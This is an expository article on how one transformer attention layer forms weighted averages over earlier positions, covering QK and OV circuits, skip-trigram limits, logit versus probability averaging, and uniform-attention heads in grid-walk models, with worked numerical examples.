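# How a single attention layer forms weighted mixtures over context positions

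## What one attention layer computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or other symbols). The transformers used in language models output, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Most parts of a transformer work on one position at a time, but attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. An attention layer consists of one or more heads that work in parallel, and each head averages information across positions. For the current position, it assigns a share to that position and to every earlier one, multiplies a vector from each position by its share, and adds up the results.

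In a model with a single attention layer, earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through these averages, and the calculation is short enough to write out in full. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did this for small language models. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, did it for even smaller models trained on artificial data, for which they could also work out in advance what the averages should be.

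### From token to logits

The model stores one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. In the design that Piotrowski and colleagues use, it also stores one for each position number, and the sum of the two is the embedding. For the token $t_s$ at position $s$,

$$x_s = W_E[t_s] + W_P[s].$$

The embedding includes the position code $W_P[s]$ because attention by itself ignores order. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that without position codes, reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs in the same way. A one-layer model without them would therefore make the same prediction after "Anna paid Ben and" as after "Ben paid Anna and". Two other designs bring position in later, so their embeddings hold only the token. The models of Elhage and colleagues add the code only to the inputs of the queries and keys described below. Rotary encoding, which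 many current language models use, rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position and stores no position vectors.

The residual stream is a vector at each position that starts as the embedding, and every later component adds its output to it. The stream itself does no processing. It has 64 dimensions in the models of Piotrowski and colleagues and tens of thousands in large language models.

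An attention head multiplies the stream by learned matrices. Call the position that receives information the destination, $d$, and a position that supplies it a source, $s$. The head computes a query $q_d = W_Q x_d$ at the destination and a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ at each source, both of some smaller dimension $d_h$. Their inner product, scaled, is the score of the pair:

$$\text{score}_{d,s} = \frac{q_d \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

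The divisor keeps the scores in a usable range. If the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the inner product has variance $d_h$, so with 64 dimensions its typical size is 8. The next step exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 8 between two scores would become a ratio of almost 3,000 to 1 between their weights. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to 2.7. Without the divisor, one source would often receive nearly all the weight, and the gradients used in training would almost vanish.

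A causal mask then sets the score of every source later than the destination to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so those sources drop out, and the model can train on all positions of a sequence at once without any position receiving the token it is supposed to predict. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$A_{d,s} = \frac{e^{\text{score}_{d,s}}}{\sum_{s' \le d} e^{\text{score}_{d,s'}}} \quad \text{for } s \le d.$$

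Every weight is positive, and the weights for each destination sum to 1. The attention pattern is the table of all these weights for one head on one sequence.

The value matrix $W_V$ maps the stream at each source down to a short value vector. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and sums the results. The output matrix $W_O$ then maps this sum back up to the size of the stream, and the head adds it to the stream at the destination.

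After attention, most transformers have an MLP, a feed-forward block that applies a nonlinear function to the stream at each position separately and adds the result back to the stream. Finally, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final stream vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Real models also rescale the stream before it enters each block (layer normalization). Before the first attention layer, this rescaling acts on each embedding alone, so it adds no information from other positions, and Elhage and colleagues fold it into the embeddings.

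### A weighted average and where it can land

Textbooks usually have the head average the value vectors first and apply the output matrix afterwards. Since both operations are linear, the order makes no difference, and applying the output matrix first leaves a simpler formula. Piotrowski and colleagues write the vector that a head adds to the stream at position $d$ as

$$c_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s, \qquad v_s = W_O W_V x_s.$$

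The vector $v_s$, the OV vector of position $s$, is what that position contributes to any destination before weighting. (Much of the literature uses $v$ for the value vector $W_V x_s$, before multiplication by the output matrix.) The stream after attention is $x_d + c_d$. With several heads, each head has its own weights and OV vectors, and the stream receives the sum of their outputs. Standard code concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which Elhage and colleagues point out is equivalent to running the heads independently and adding their outputs.

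Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, $c_d$ lies in the convex hull of the OV vectors, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. With two sources weighted $A$ and $1-A$, the mixture is $A v_1 + (1-A) v_2 = v_2 + A(v_1 - v_2)$, the point a fraction $A$ of the way from $v_2$ to $v_1$. Since $A$ is between 0 and 1, this point is on the segment between the two vectors. A third source moves it some fraction of the way towards $v_3$, which keeps it in the triangle formed by the three vectors, and the same reasoning extends to any number of sources. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* describes attention as performing "interpolation rather than extrapolation".

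A small example shows all the steps after the scores. Let the sequence have three positions, and let the OV vectors be zero in all but two dimensions of the stream, with

$$v_1 = (4, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 4), \quad v_3 = (-4, -4).$$

The scores below are made up; they are logarithms of small whole numbers, so that the weights come out even.

| Destination | Scores for sources 1, 2, 3 | After exponentiation | Weights | Output $c_d$ |
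|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, masked, masked | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | 1.10, 0, masked | 3, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | (3, 1) |
| 3 | 0, 0.69, 1.61 | 1, 2, 5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | (−2, −1.5) |

In the last row the exponentials sum to 8, so the weights are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. The first coordinate of the output is $0.125 \times 4 + 0.625 \times (-4) = -2$ and the second is $0.25 \times 4 + 0.625 \times (-4) = -1.5$. The point lies inside the triangle with corners $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, closest to $v_3$, which has the largest weight. In the first row, position 1 has only itself as a source, so its weight is 1 whatever its score.

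Whatever the scores, the head cannot output (4, 4), the sum of $v_1$ and $v_2$, because that point is outside the triangle. It also cannot output (0, −4), the opposite of $v_2$. The head can lower a source's weight towards zero, which shifts that weight to the other sources, but it cannot subtract the source's contribution. This restriction applies only to the head's output, so the stream can still leave the triangle. For example, if the embedding at position 3 is (−3, 1) in these two dimensions, the stream after attention is at (−5, −0.5), which is outside.

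### Two circuits in one head

The four matrices of a head appear in the formulas only in pairs. The score depends on $x_d^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s$ and the OV vector on $W_O W_V x_s$, so two different choices of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with the same product $W_Q^\top W_K$ give the same model. Elhage and colleagues therefore divide a head into a QK circuit, which sets the weights, and an OV circuit, which sets what a source contributes once it has weight. The score depends on both the destination and the source, but the OV vector depends only on the source, so two destinations that give a source the same weight receive the same contribution from it, whatever tokens are at those destinations.

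Because of this division, a picture of the attention pattern shows only half of what a head does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, using the same regrouping of the formula, and then measured the other half in BERT, a widely used language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Averaged over the heads, the standard deviation of the OV vectors' lengths was 22 percent of the mean length. Two sources with equal weights can therefore contribute quite different amounts to the stream, and their contributions can also differ in direction.

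Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately, even though the same embeddings feed both. They imagine running the model once on a sequence, recording its attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded weights in place of the computed ones. The second run doesn't need the softmax, which is the only nonlinear step in the head. The weights are constants and each OV vector is a matrix times an embedding, so the output is a linear function of the embeddings. If the model has no MLP, the logits are also linear in the embeddings (leaving aside the final rescaling), and they split into one term for the current token's own embedding and one for each source in each head. If the model has an MLP, the computation is linear only up to the neurons' activation function.

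The frozen pattern can be used to analyze the head's output on one sequence, but not to predict its output on a different input. Suppose, in the example, that the embedding at position 2 doubles. Its OV vector doubles to (0, 8). With the weights frozen at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625, the output at position 3 moves from (−2, −1.5) to (−2, −0.5), as linearity requires. In the real head, the key at position 2 also doubles. Its score rises from 0.69 to 1.39, the exponentials become 1, 4 and 5, the weights become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the output becomes (−1.6, 1.2). Most of this movement comes from the change in the weights. The linear account therefore gives the exact contribution of each source to a given prediction, but calculating the effect of replacing a token also requires the QK circuit.

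### What a single layer rules out

Here, a one-layer transformer has one attention layer, with or without an MLP after it. The models of Elhage and colleagues have no MLP and those of Piotrowski and colleagues do, but in both, only the attention layer moves information between positions. Its input is only the embeddings, so each score is a fixed function of two tokens and their positions, and each OV vector is a fixed function of one token and its position. Each attention weight depends on the whole sequence up to the destination, but only because the softmax divides by a sum over all the sources.

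Such a model has a finite list of OV vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues used three tokens and sequences of up to ten positions, so each head has thirty OV vectors and uses only those for all 59,049 possible ten-token sequences. The OV vectors of a trained model can have an even simpler structure. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes small transformers that predict the next move of a random walk on a grid, with the four moves as tokens. In one of the paper's single-layer models, each OV vector is very nearly the sum of a constant, a vector for the move and a vector for the position. The interaction between move and position accounts for less than 0.002 percent of the variance.

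A second attention layer removes the restriction, because its queries, keys and values come from a stream to which the first layer has already added context. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads appear only in models with at least two attention layers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and gives its weight to the token right after it, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. To score that token highly, the head needs the token's key to carry information about the token before it. In a one-layer model, the key at position $s$ depends only on the token at $s$ and on $s$ itself, so it can't carry that information. A single layer can only use rules that link a source token directly to the current one, such as the skip-trigram ("A earlier, B now, so C next").

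A mechanistic account of a one-layer model, which explains what the attention layer computes and why training led there, must predict the attention weights, the OV vectors and the embeddings. The embeddings matter both because the other two derive from them and because the current token reaches the MLP by two paths, as the embedding $x_d$ already in the stream and as $A_{d,d} v_d$, the share that the position gives to itself. The MLP receives only the total. An earlier token arrives only as the product $A_{d,s} v_s$, and a small weight on a long vector can give the same product as a large weight on a short one. A theory could therefore predict the stream after attention correctly and still be wrong about how the head produces it, which is why Piotrowski and colleagues derive a separate prediction for each of the three.

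## What an attended position contributes to the prediction

Plotting an attention pattern shows which positions receive weight. An OV vector is harder to read because its numbers have no labels. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which tries to redesign attention so that these numbers are labeled, calls the OV circuit "the opaque half" of a head.

In a one-layer model without an MLP, the logits are linear in the head's output, so the product $W_U v_s$ gives the amount that position $s$ would add to the logit of each token in the vocabulary if its attention weight were 1. Elhage and colleagues based their account of one-layer models on this fact. Their typical model had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

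### Two tables per head

Writing out the whole model gives the logits at position $d$ as a sum:

$$\text{logits}_d = W_U W_E[t_d] + \sum_h \sum_{s \le d} A^h_{d,s}\, W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E[t_s].$$

Each term follows one route from a token to the logits, a decomposition that Elhage and colleagues call path expansion. The term $W_U W_E[t_d]$ is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics, or which tokens tend to follow which. A model with no attention layer has only this term, so at best it matches the log-probability of each next token given the current one. In a one-layer model, the heads also predict part of what follows the current token, and the direct path covers the remainder. This often includes pairs that general grammar rules would not predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

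Each head adds two more tables, both with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Let B be the current token, A an earlier one and C a candidate for the next. The QK table holds the score that B gives to A (before scaling, and leaving position aside):

$$\text{QK}(B, A) = W_E[B]^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_E[A].$$

The OV table holds the amount that A, at full weight, adds to the logit of C:

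$$\text{OV}(A, C) = \big(W_U W_O W_V W_E[A]\big)_C.$$

If B gives A a weight of 0.3 and OV(A, C) is 5, the head adds 1.5 to the logit of C. When QK(B, A) and OV(A, C) are both large, the head implements a skip-trigram from A and B to C. Elhage and colleagues found one from "Israel" and a current "K" to "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

Each table has 2.5 billion entries, but the model doesn't store them individually. The table is the product of a 50,000-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-50,000 matrix, which together hold 6.4 million numbers, so its entries can't vary independently. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025), which uses the same tables to measure how much knowledge an attention layer can store, expresses this limit as a rank. The rank of a head's QK or OV table is at most the dimension of the head, and the rank of the direct path is at most the width of the stream. The paper finds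 that capacity depends more on the dimension of the values than on that of the queries and keys.

Adding 5 to every score for one destination doesn't change the attention weights, because the softmax divides out the common factor. A QK entry is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other entries for the same current token. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to put different current tokens on one scale. An entry near zero can also mislead, since another head may already have the same effect. The weight A receives also depends on all the other tokens in the sequence, so the two tables don't give a fixed list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths.

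### Heads that copy

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. When such a head attends to a token, it raises the logit of that same token and, to a lesser degree, of similar ones. The QK table directs the weight to tokens that could plausibly come next, so an earlier word becomes more likely to recur only where it would fit after the current word.

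Some heads can copy a word even when the tokenizer splits its two occurrences differently. A tokenizer may have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but split the name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it, such as after an opening quotation mark. When the current token is "R", these heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of table entries. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue roughly means that a set of tokens, perhaps all plural words, raise one another's logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large excess of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads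 in their example copied significantly, which agreed with what they saw in the tables.

They warn that the measure can fail, and a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to see how. Suppose that attending to token 1 adds 4 to the logit of token 1 and −2 to that of token 2, while attending to token 2 adds 3 to the logit of token 1 and −1 to its own:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{with eigenvalues 2 and 1.}$$

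(Each column holds the effects of one source.) Both eigenvalues are positive, but the head favors token 1 whichever token it attends to, and token 2 lowers its own logit. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, here 4 − 1 = 3, so a table with only positive eigenvalues raises tokens' own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues accepted the count as strong evidence, not proof. Olah explains in *Revisiting A Mathematical Framework with the Language of Features* that in 2021 he and his co-authors had no way to extract features, the meaningful directions that a model packs into its stream, so they used eigenvalues to describe what they would more naturally have described with features.

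A few heads depend mainly on position. One of them attends either to the current token or to the one just before it. The QK table can't show this because it contains only the token-with-token part of the score, and the position codes in the queries and keys add other parts. These codes are made of sine waves, so shifting by a fixed number of positions rotates them. If the head's query and key matrices contain the right rotation, the score peaks at one distance, whatever the tokens are. The values contain no position code, so a positional head's OV table can be read like any other head's.

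### Which statistics fill the tables

Elhage and colleagues computed their tables from trained models. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived what such tables should contain early in training. They studied attention-only transformers in which every token has its own dimension, so the weight matrices are already tables over the vocabulary. If these matrices start at or near zero, the early steps of gradient descent make each one, to a first approximation, a product of statistics of the training text.

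Three statistics suffice for the direct path and the OV table. The bigram matrix $\bar{B}$ records how often one token directly follows another, less a constant that makes each row sum to zero. The context matrix $\bar{\Phi}$ records how often a token appears anywhere before another. The product $\bar{B}^\top \bar{B}$ measures interchangeability: it is large for two frequent tokens that tend to follow the same words, as "car" and "truck" both follow "red". For a single layer, leaving out constant factors, the direct path is $\bar{B}$ and the OV table is

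$$\bar{\Phi}^\top \bar{B}^\top \bar{B}.$$

When the source is "pond", the context matrix promotes tokens that tend to come later in texts that mention a pond, such as "fish", and the interchangeability matrix spreads the effect to tokens that occur in the same places as "fish". The QK table uses the same components and gives a source a high score when the tokens it promotes are the ones that tend to follow the current token. The formula also suggests a reason for copying. Words recur within a text, and in the stories that Im and colleagues used, "fish" is among the tokens that the context matrix links most strongly to "fish".

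The matrices grow at very different speeds. For one layer, 200-token sequences and a learning rate of 0.005, the informal statement of the theorem covers eight steps, after which the coefficient of the bigram statistic is 0.04, that of the value matrix is 0.0007, and that of the QK table is 0.0000002. The model therefore learns bigrams first, and when it starts to learn what each source should contribute, its scores are still almost zero. Equal scores give equal weights, so at this stage a head averages over all the positions available to it.

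The formulas are guaranteed to hold for only eight steps, but in practice they hold for longer. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with the vocabulary cut to 3,000 words. They compared the learned matrices with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction and ignores their size. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. At ten times that rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The model was still weak at that point, since a loss of 5.35 corresponds to choosing among about 210 equally likely words.

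Im and colleagues also compared their statistics with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout training. Pythia has MLPs and many heads per layer, so this test is less direct. They averaged the query-key products over the heads and compared correlations between tokens instead of the tables themselves. Early in training, the match was strong in every layer for the token representations, and in every layer but the first for attention. As training continued, the weights moved away from the predicted statistics, starting in the earlier layers. The derivation therefore describes the tables early in training, and a fully trained head may differ substantially from it.

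### "Keep in mind" and "keep in bay"

The split into two tables has a consequence that Elhage and colleagues could check in their models. For a given source A, a head adds to the logit of C a weight that depends on A and B, times an OV entry that depends on A and C. They write this as

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c).$$

When a head attends from token B to an earlier token A, its contribution to the logit of a next token C is the attention weight on A times the OV entry from A to C. The weight depends on A, B and the other tokens in the sequence, but not on C, and the OV entry does not depend on B. Suppose a head has learned that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". It must then give "keep" some weight from both "in" and "at", and the OV entries of "keep" must be positive for both "mind" and "bay". The products for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" are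 then also positive, so the head raises the logits of these wrong continuations along with the right ones.

The following table uses made-up numbers and includes the direct path.

| Phrase | Weight on "keep" | OV entry | Head adds | Direct path adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| keep … in bay | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| keep … at mind | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
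| keep … at bay | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

"Keep" adds more to the logit of "mind" than to that of "bay" in both contexts, and no choice of attention weights can reverse this, because the weights are never negative. The model still ranks the right word first after both "in" and "at", but only because the direct path holds the bigrams "in mind" and "at bay". In a sentence with "keep", the head still wrongly multiplies the odds of "bay" after "in" by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, relative to any token whose logit it leaves unchanged.

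Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables, though they chose the published examples because they were interesting. They did not measure how much the errors reduced the models' accuracy, and they guessed that larger models partly mask them. The finding is valuable because the formula exactly explains behavior that looks senseless from the outside.

Training can't remove the error within a single head. In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) point out that there are two ways to make "keep … in mind" more likely. A larger weight from "in" to "keep" also promotes "keep … in bay", and shifting the OV entries of "keep" towards "mind" takes probability away from "keep … at bay". They propose a new layer that assigns weights to pairs of sources, with a contribution that depends on both members of the pair. In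 their example, "keep" and "deadline" together favor "mind" after "in". The pair may also include the current token, so the contribution can depend jointly on "keep" and "in", which isn't possible in an ordinary head. For a sequence of $L$ tokens, a direct implementation does work proportional to $L^3$ instead of $L^2$, although they describe approximations that avoid this.

An ordinary layer can also use more heads, one for "keep … in mind" and another for "keep … at bay". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that this stops working once a source token takes part in more skip-trigrams than there are heads. The skip-trigrams can't each have their own head, so the model may have to spread them over several heads.

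### Averaging logits is not averaging probabilities

In their discussion of skip-trigrams, Ustaomeroglu and Qu simplify the model by treating the head's weighted average as the next-token distribution, so the head averages a probability distribution from each source. The models of Elhage and colleagues instead average contributions to the logits, then apply the final softmax. The "keep in bay" error occurs in both versions, but their predictions generally differ.

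Suppose there are two possible next tokens and two sources, each with weight 1/2. One source favors the tokens with probabilities (0.98, 0.02) and the other with (0.5, 0.5). Averaging the probabilities gives the first token (0.98 + 0.5)/2 = 0.74. If the OV vectors carry log-probabilities instead, the head averages those, and the softmax exponentiates the result. Half the sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of a square root, so the two tokens end up in the proportion

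$$\sqrt{0.98 \times 0.5} : \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.5} = 0.7 : 0.1,$$

and the first token gets 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. With other weights, the prediction is proportional to the product of the sources' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. This is a weighted geometric mean, where a mixture of probabilities is an arithmetic one.

The gap widens when one source is very confident. If the confident source gives the second token a probability of one in a million, the mixture barely changes, because the undecided source alone contributes 0.25 to that token's probability. Averaging the log-probabilities instead gives the token a probability of about 0.001, so one source can nearly rule out a token even at half weight.

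When two sources disagree, averaging their log-probabilities can also raise the probability of a token to which both assign low probability. Suppose one source predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) over three tokens and the other predicts (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). The mixture leaves the third token at 0.01, but averaging log-probabilities and renormalizing raises it to 0.048. Each of the first two tokens has a low probability under one source, which pulls its average down. The third has the same probability under both sources, so its average stays the same and its share grows after renormalization.

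The right answer depends on the data. If the text is equally likely to be of two kinds, and each source gives the correct distribution for one of them, the true probability is the mixture, 0.74, and the model that averages logits is overconfident. If the sources are instead independent pieces of evidence about the next token, with no initial preference between the tokens, their contributions multiply, so their logarithms add. The correct probability in the two-token example is then 0.98, which a head with both weights at 1/2 would produce if its OV vectors were twice as long.

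An MLP after the attention layer could turn the average into a true mixture, but only if the OV vectors also change, because averaging logits loses information. Only the gaps between logits affect the prediction, and in the two-token example the average gap is $\ln 7$. Two sources that both predict (0.875, 0.125) have the same average gap, but their mixture gives the first token a probability of 0.875, compared with 0.74 in the example. An MLP that receives only the average gap can't distinguish the two cases.

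The OV vectors would therefore have to carry probabilities. The head's weighted average is then the mixture, (0.74, 0.26), and the MLP has to take the logarithm of each entry, giving −0.30 and −1.35. The softmax exponentiates these and returns 0.74 and 0.26. An attention-only model has no such step, because no matrix can take a logarithm. If its unembedding passed on 0.74 and 0.26 as logits, the first token would get a probability of only 0.62. The MLP must also cancel the untransformed average, which is still in the residual stream, unless the unembedding ignores the dimensions that hold it. The logarithm is hardest to approximate for rare tokens, because it is steep near zero. Mistaking 0.001 for 0.002 shifts the logit as much as mistaking 0.4 for 0.8.

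Path expansion still works up to the MLP's neurons. For each head, one can compute how much each token raises or lowers a neuron's input if the head attends to it. After the activation function, each neuron's effect on the logits is linear again. But no table over single tokens can capture the activation function itself, because a token's effect on the neuron's output depends on what the other tokens add to its input.

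### From token tables to features

Researchers started with one-layer models without MLPs in 2021 because they could analyze them completely. In a standard transformer, MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters, and heads after the first layer read a residual stream that other components have already added to. Researchers have still kept computing the QK and OV tables. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses both to study small models. For full language models, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes the OV table as a set of scores between source and target tokens. It also mentions a variant that first passes the embeddings through the model's first MLP, so that the input looks more like what a later head receives. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) splits the OV matrices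 of selected heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B into their main directions and translates these into tokens.

These methods use only the weights. One can also measure what a head does on real text. For example, in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) average attention over a corpus for each pair of tokens.

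A head deep in a model can have a simple QK and OV circuit that a token table would not show. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a model with few nonzero weights, which has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The first MLP has one neuron that is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The key makes the head attend to the opening mark, whichever kind it is, and the sign of the value determines which mark the head promotes. Elhage and colleagues described the same roles for the QK and OV circuits, but with tokens instead of neurons.

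Most models have no such neurons, and their features share dimensions. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) therefore explain attention patterns on particular prompts by interactions between features extracted from the model. Reading a whole model from its weights is harder. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard "interference weights" as a central obstacle. When features overlap in the stream, multiplying the matrices produces connections between unrelated features. The vocabulary tables have the same problem, since 50,000 token vectors can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. Many small table entries may be by-products of this overlap, though a large one may reflect a learned rule.

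A single head may be the wrong unit of analysis. In a Transformer Circuits Thread update, Anthropic researchers report significant evidence that language models spread attention features over several heads. They also found that the number of OV dimensions a feature uses varies continuously, from one, which is enough for a skip-trigram, to many, which is enough to copy large amounts of information. They had thought features might cluster at these two extremes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result from the weights. They split the matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any given input. The rest can be removed, even in the most damaging combination, without much effect on the output. The pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads.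 For example, one query piece, active on certain forms of verbs like "to be", combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb, so a table for any one head would contain only part of the rule.

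## Equal weights: how a head computes averages and counts

Attention weights are simplest when all the scores for a destination are equal. At position $t$ the head has $t$ sources, and if each has the same score $k$, the softmax gives each the same share:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{e^{k}}{t\,e^{k}} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad c_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} v_s.$$

If every position up to $t$ has the same score $k$, each gets a weight of $1/t$, and the head outputs the mean of their OV vectors. Since $k$ cancels in the softmax, it doesn't matter why the scores are equal. The query or key matrix may be close to zero, or all the keys may be alike. In the derivation by Im and colleagues, both matrices are close to zero early in training. The scores don't have to be exactly equal. If no two differ by more than 0.1, every weight is within about 10 percent of $1/t$.

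Equal weights suit data in which every past token matters equally. In a walk on a grid, a step to the right shifts the current location by one unit whether it came first or last. In other data, such as the hidden-state process Mess3, older tokens matter less, so equal weights would be wrong. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* uses grid walks to study what a trained head averages.

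### Walks that must end at a fixed point

Each walk starts at the origin and has 20 moves, each one unit left, right, up or down. It must end at a prescribed point, and all paths that do so are equally likely. In the first of the paper's three variants, the walk returns to the origin. In the second, it ends at (−4, 0) or (4, 0) with equal probability. In the third, it returns to the origin but must avoid obstacles at (±1, 0) and (±3, 0). The transformers receive sequences of eight moves with no start token, so they predict each move after the first from the one to seven moves before it.

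Earlier moves help predict the next one only because the endpoint is fixed. A walk that has drifted to the right has to come back, so a move to the left becomes more likely. If the endpoint were free, each move would have probability 1/4 whatever came before. The probabilities for the next move depend only on the current location, $(X_t, Y_t)$, and the number of moves made so far, $t$, so the order of the earlier moves doesn't matter.

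For the first variant, the probabilities have a short formula. Let $u = X_t + Y_t$ and $v = X_t - Y_t$. Every move changes both $u$ and $v$ by one, up or down, and the four combinations correspond to the four moves. A move to the left lowers both. To bring $u$ back to zero, the walk must lower it in $(20 - t + u)/2$ of the remaining $20 - t$ moves. All orders are equally likely, so the next move lowers $u$ with probability $\tfrac12\big(1 + \tfrac{u}{20-t}\big)$. The same holds for $v$, independently, and therefore

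$$\Pr(\text{left}) = \frac14\left(1 + \frac{u}{20-t}\right)\left(1 + \frac{v}{20-t}\right).$$

The table follows one walk through its first four moves. The mean displacement is the location divided by the number of moves.

| Moves so far | $t$ | Location | Mean displacement | Probability of left next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.277 |
| right, right | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.309 |
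| right, right, up | 3 | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.311 |
| right, right, up, left | 4 | (1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.281 |

The first two rows have the same mean displacement but different probabilities, so a model that averages moves also needs to know $t$.

### How the head adds up the moves

In the trained models, the head spreads its weight almost evenly over the moves so far. Its OV vectors, as described earlier, are very nearly sums of a constant, a code for the move and a code for the position. Writing $m_s$ for the move at position $s$,

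$$v_s \approx b + a_{m_s} + p_s.$$

This holds even though layer normalization, which is applied to the embedding before the value matrix, could have mixed move and position. The four move codes lie in a plane, and opposite moves point in nearly opposite directions, so $a_{\text{left}} \approx -a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{down}} \approx -a_{\text{up}}$.

These three properties determine the head's output. Averaging the OV vectors with weights $1/t$ gives

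$$c_t \approx b + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} a_{m_s} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} p_s.$$

In the first sum, each left cancels a right and each down cancels an up. What remains is the net number of moves to the right, which is $X_t$, times $a_{\text{right}}$, plus the net number of moves up, $Y_t$, times $a_{\text{up}}$. The second sum doesn't involve the moves at all. Calling it $h_t$,

$$c_t \approx b + \frac{X_t}{t}\, a_{\text{right}} + \frac{Y_t}{t}\, a_{\text{up}} + h_t.$$

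For the moves right, right, up, left, the codes sum to $2a_{\text{right}} + a_{\text{up}} - a_{\text{right}}$. Dividing by 4 gives $0.25\,a_{\text{right}} + 0.25\,a_{\text{up}}$, which is the mean displacement (0.25, 0.25) shown in the table.

This result requires all three properties. If the weights fell with distance, recent moves would count for more than early ones. If move and position interacted, a step right would contribute different vectors at positions 2 and 5. If the codes for left and right weren't opposite, a step left would not cancel a step right.

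The remaining term, $h_t$, is a time code because it depends only on $t$. The paper finds that it varies mostly along one direction, where its value is close to $\log t$. A second direction accounts for about 6 percent of its variance, so the logarithm is an approximation. To check the derivation, the paper removes the part of the measured attention output that the mean displacement explains. The average of the remainder at each time step almost exactly matches the average of the position codes.

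The MLP then has to turn mean displacement and time into probabilities. The head supplies $u/t$, and multiplying it by $t/(20-t)$ gives the $u/(20-t)$ in the formula for a move to the left. In the last row of the table, $u/t$ is 0.5 and $t/(20-t)$ is 4/16, so their product is 0.125. A weighted average can't multiply two of its own components, so this step needs the MLP's nonlinearity.

### Testing the coordinates

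The paper trains 36 transformers, with one or two layers, one or two heads and three head sizes for each variant. All of them come within 0.015 percent of the lowest possible loss. Researchers usually look for a quantity inside a model with a probe, a linear map that predicts the quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the quantity is present, perhaps alongside much else, so the paper also fits the reverse map, which predicts the stream after attention from three numbers, $X_t/t$, $Y_t/t$ and $\log t$. This map explains between 86 and 99 percent of the variance ($R^2$ of 0.86 to 0.99). Since the stream has at least 32 dimensions, this is strong evidence that the attention layer produces little else.

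Before fitting, the paper averages the activations over all paths that reach the same location at the same time. This removes any differences between those paths, so the reverse fit can't test whether the order of the moves affects the stream.

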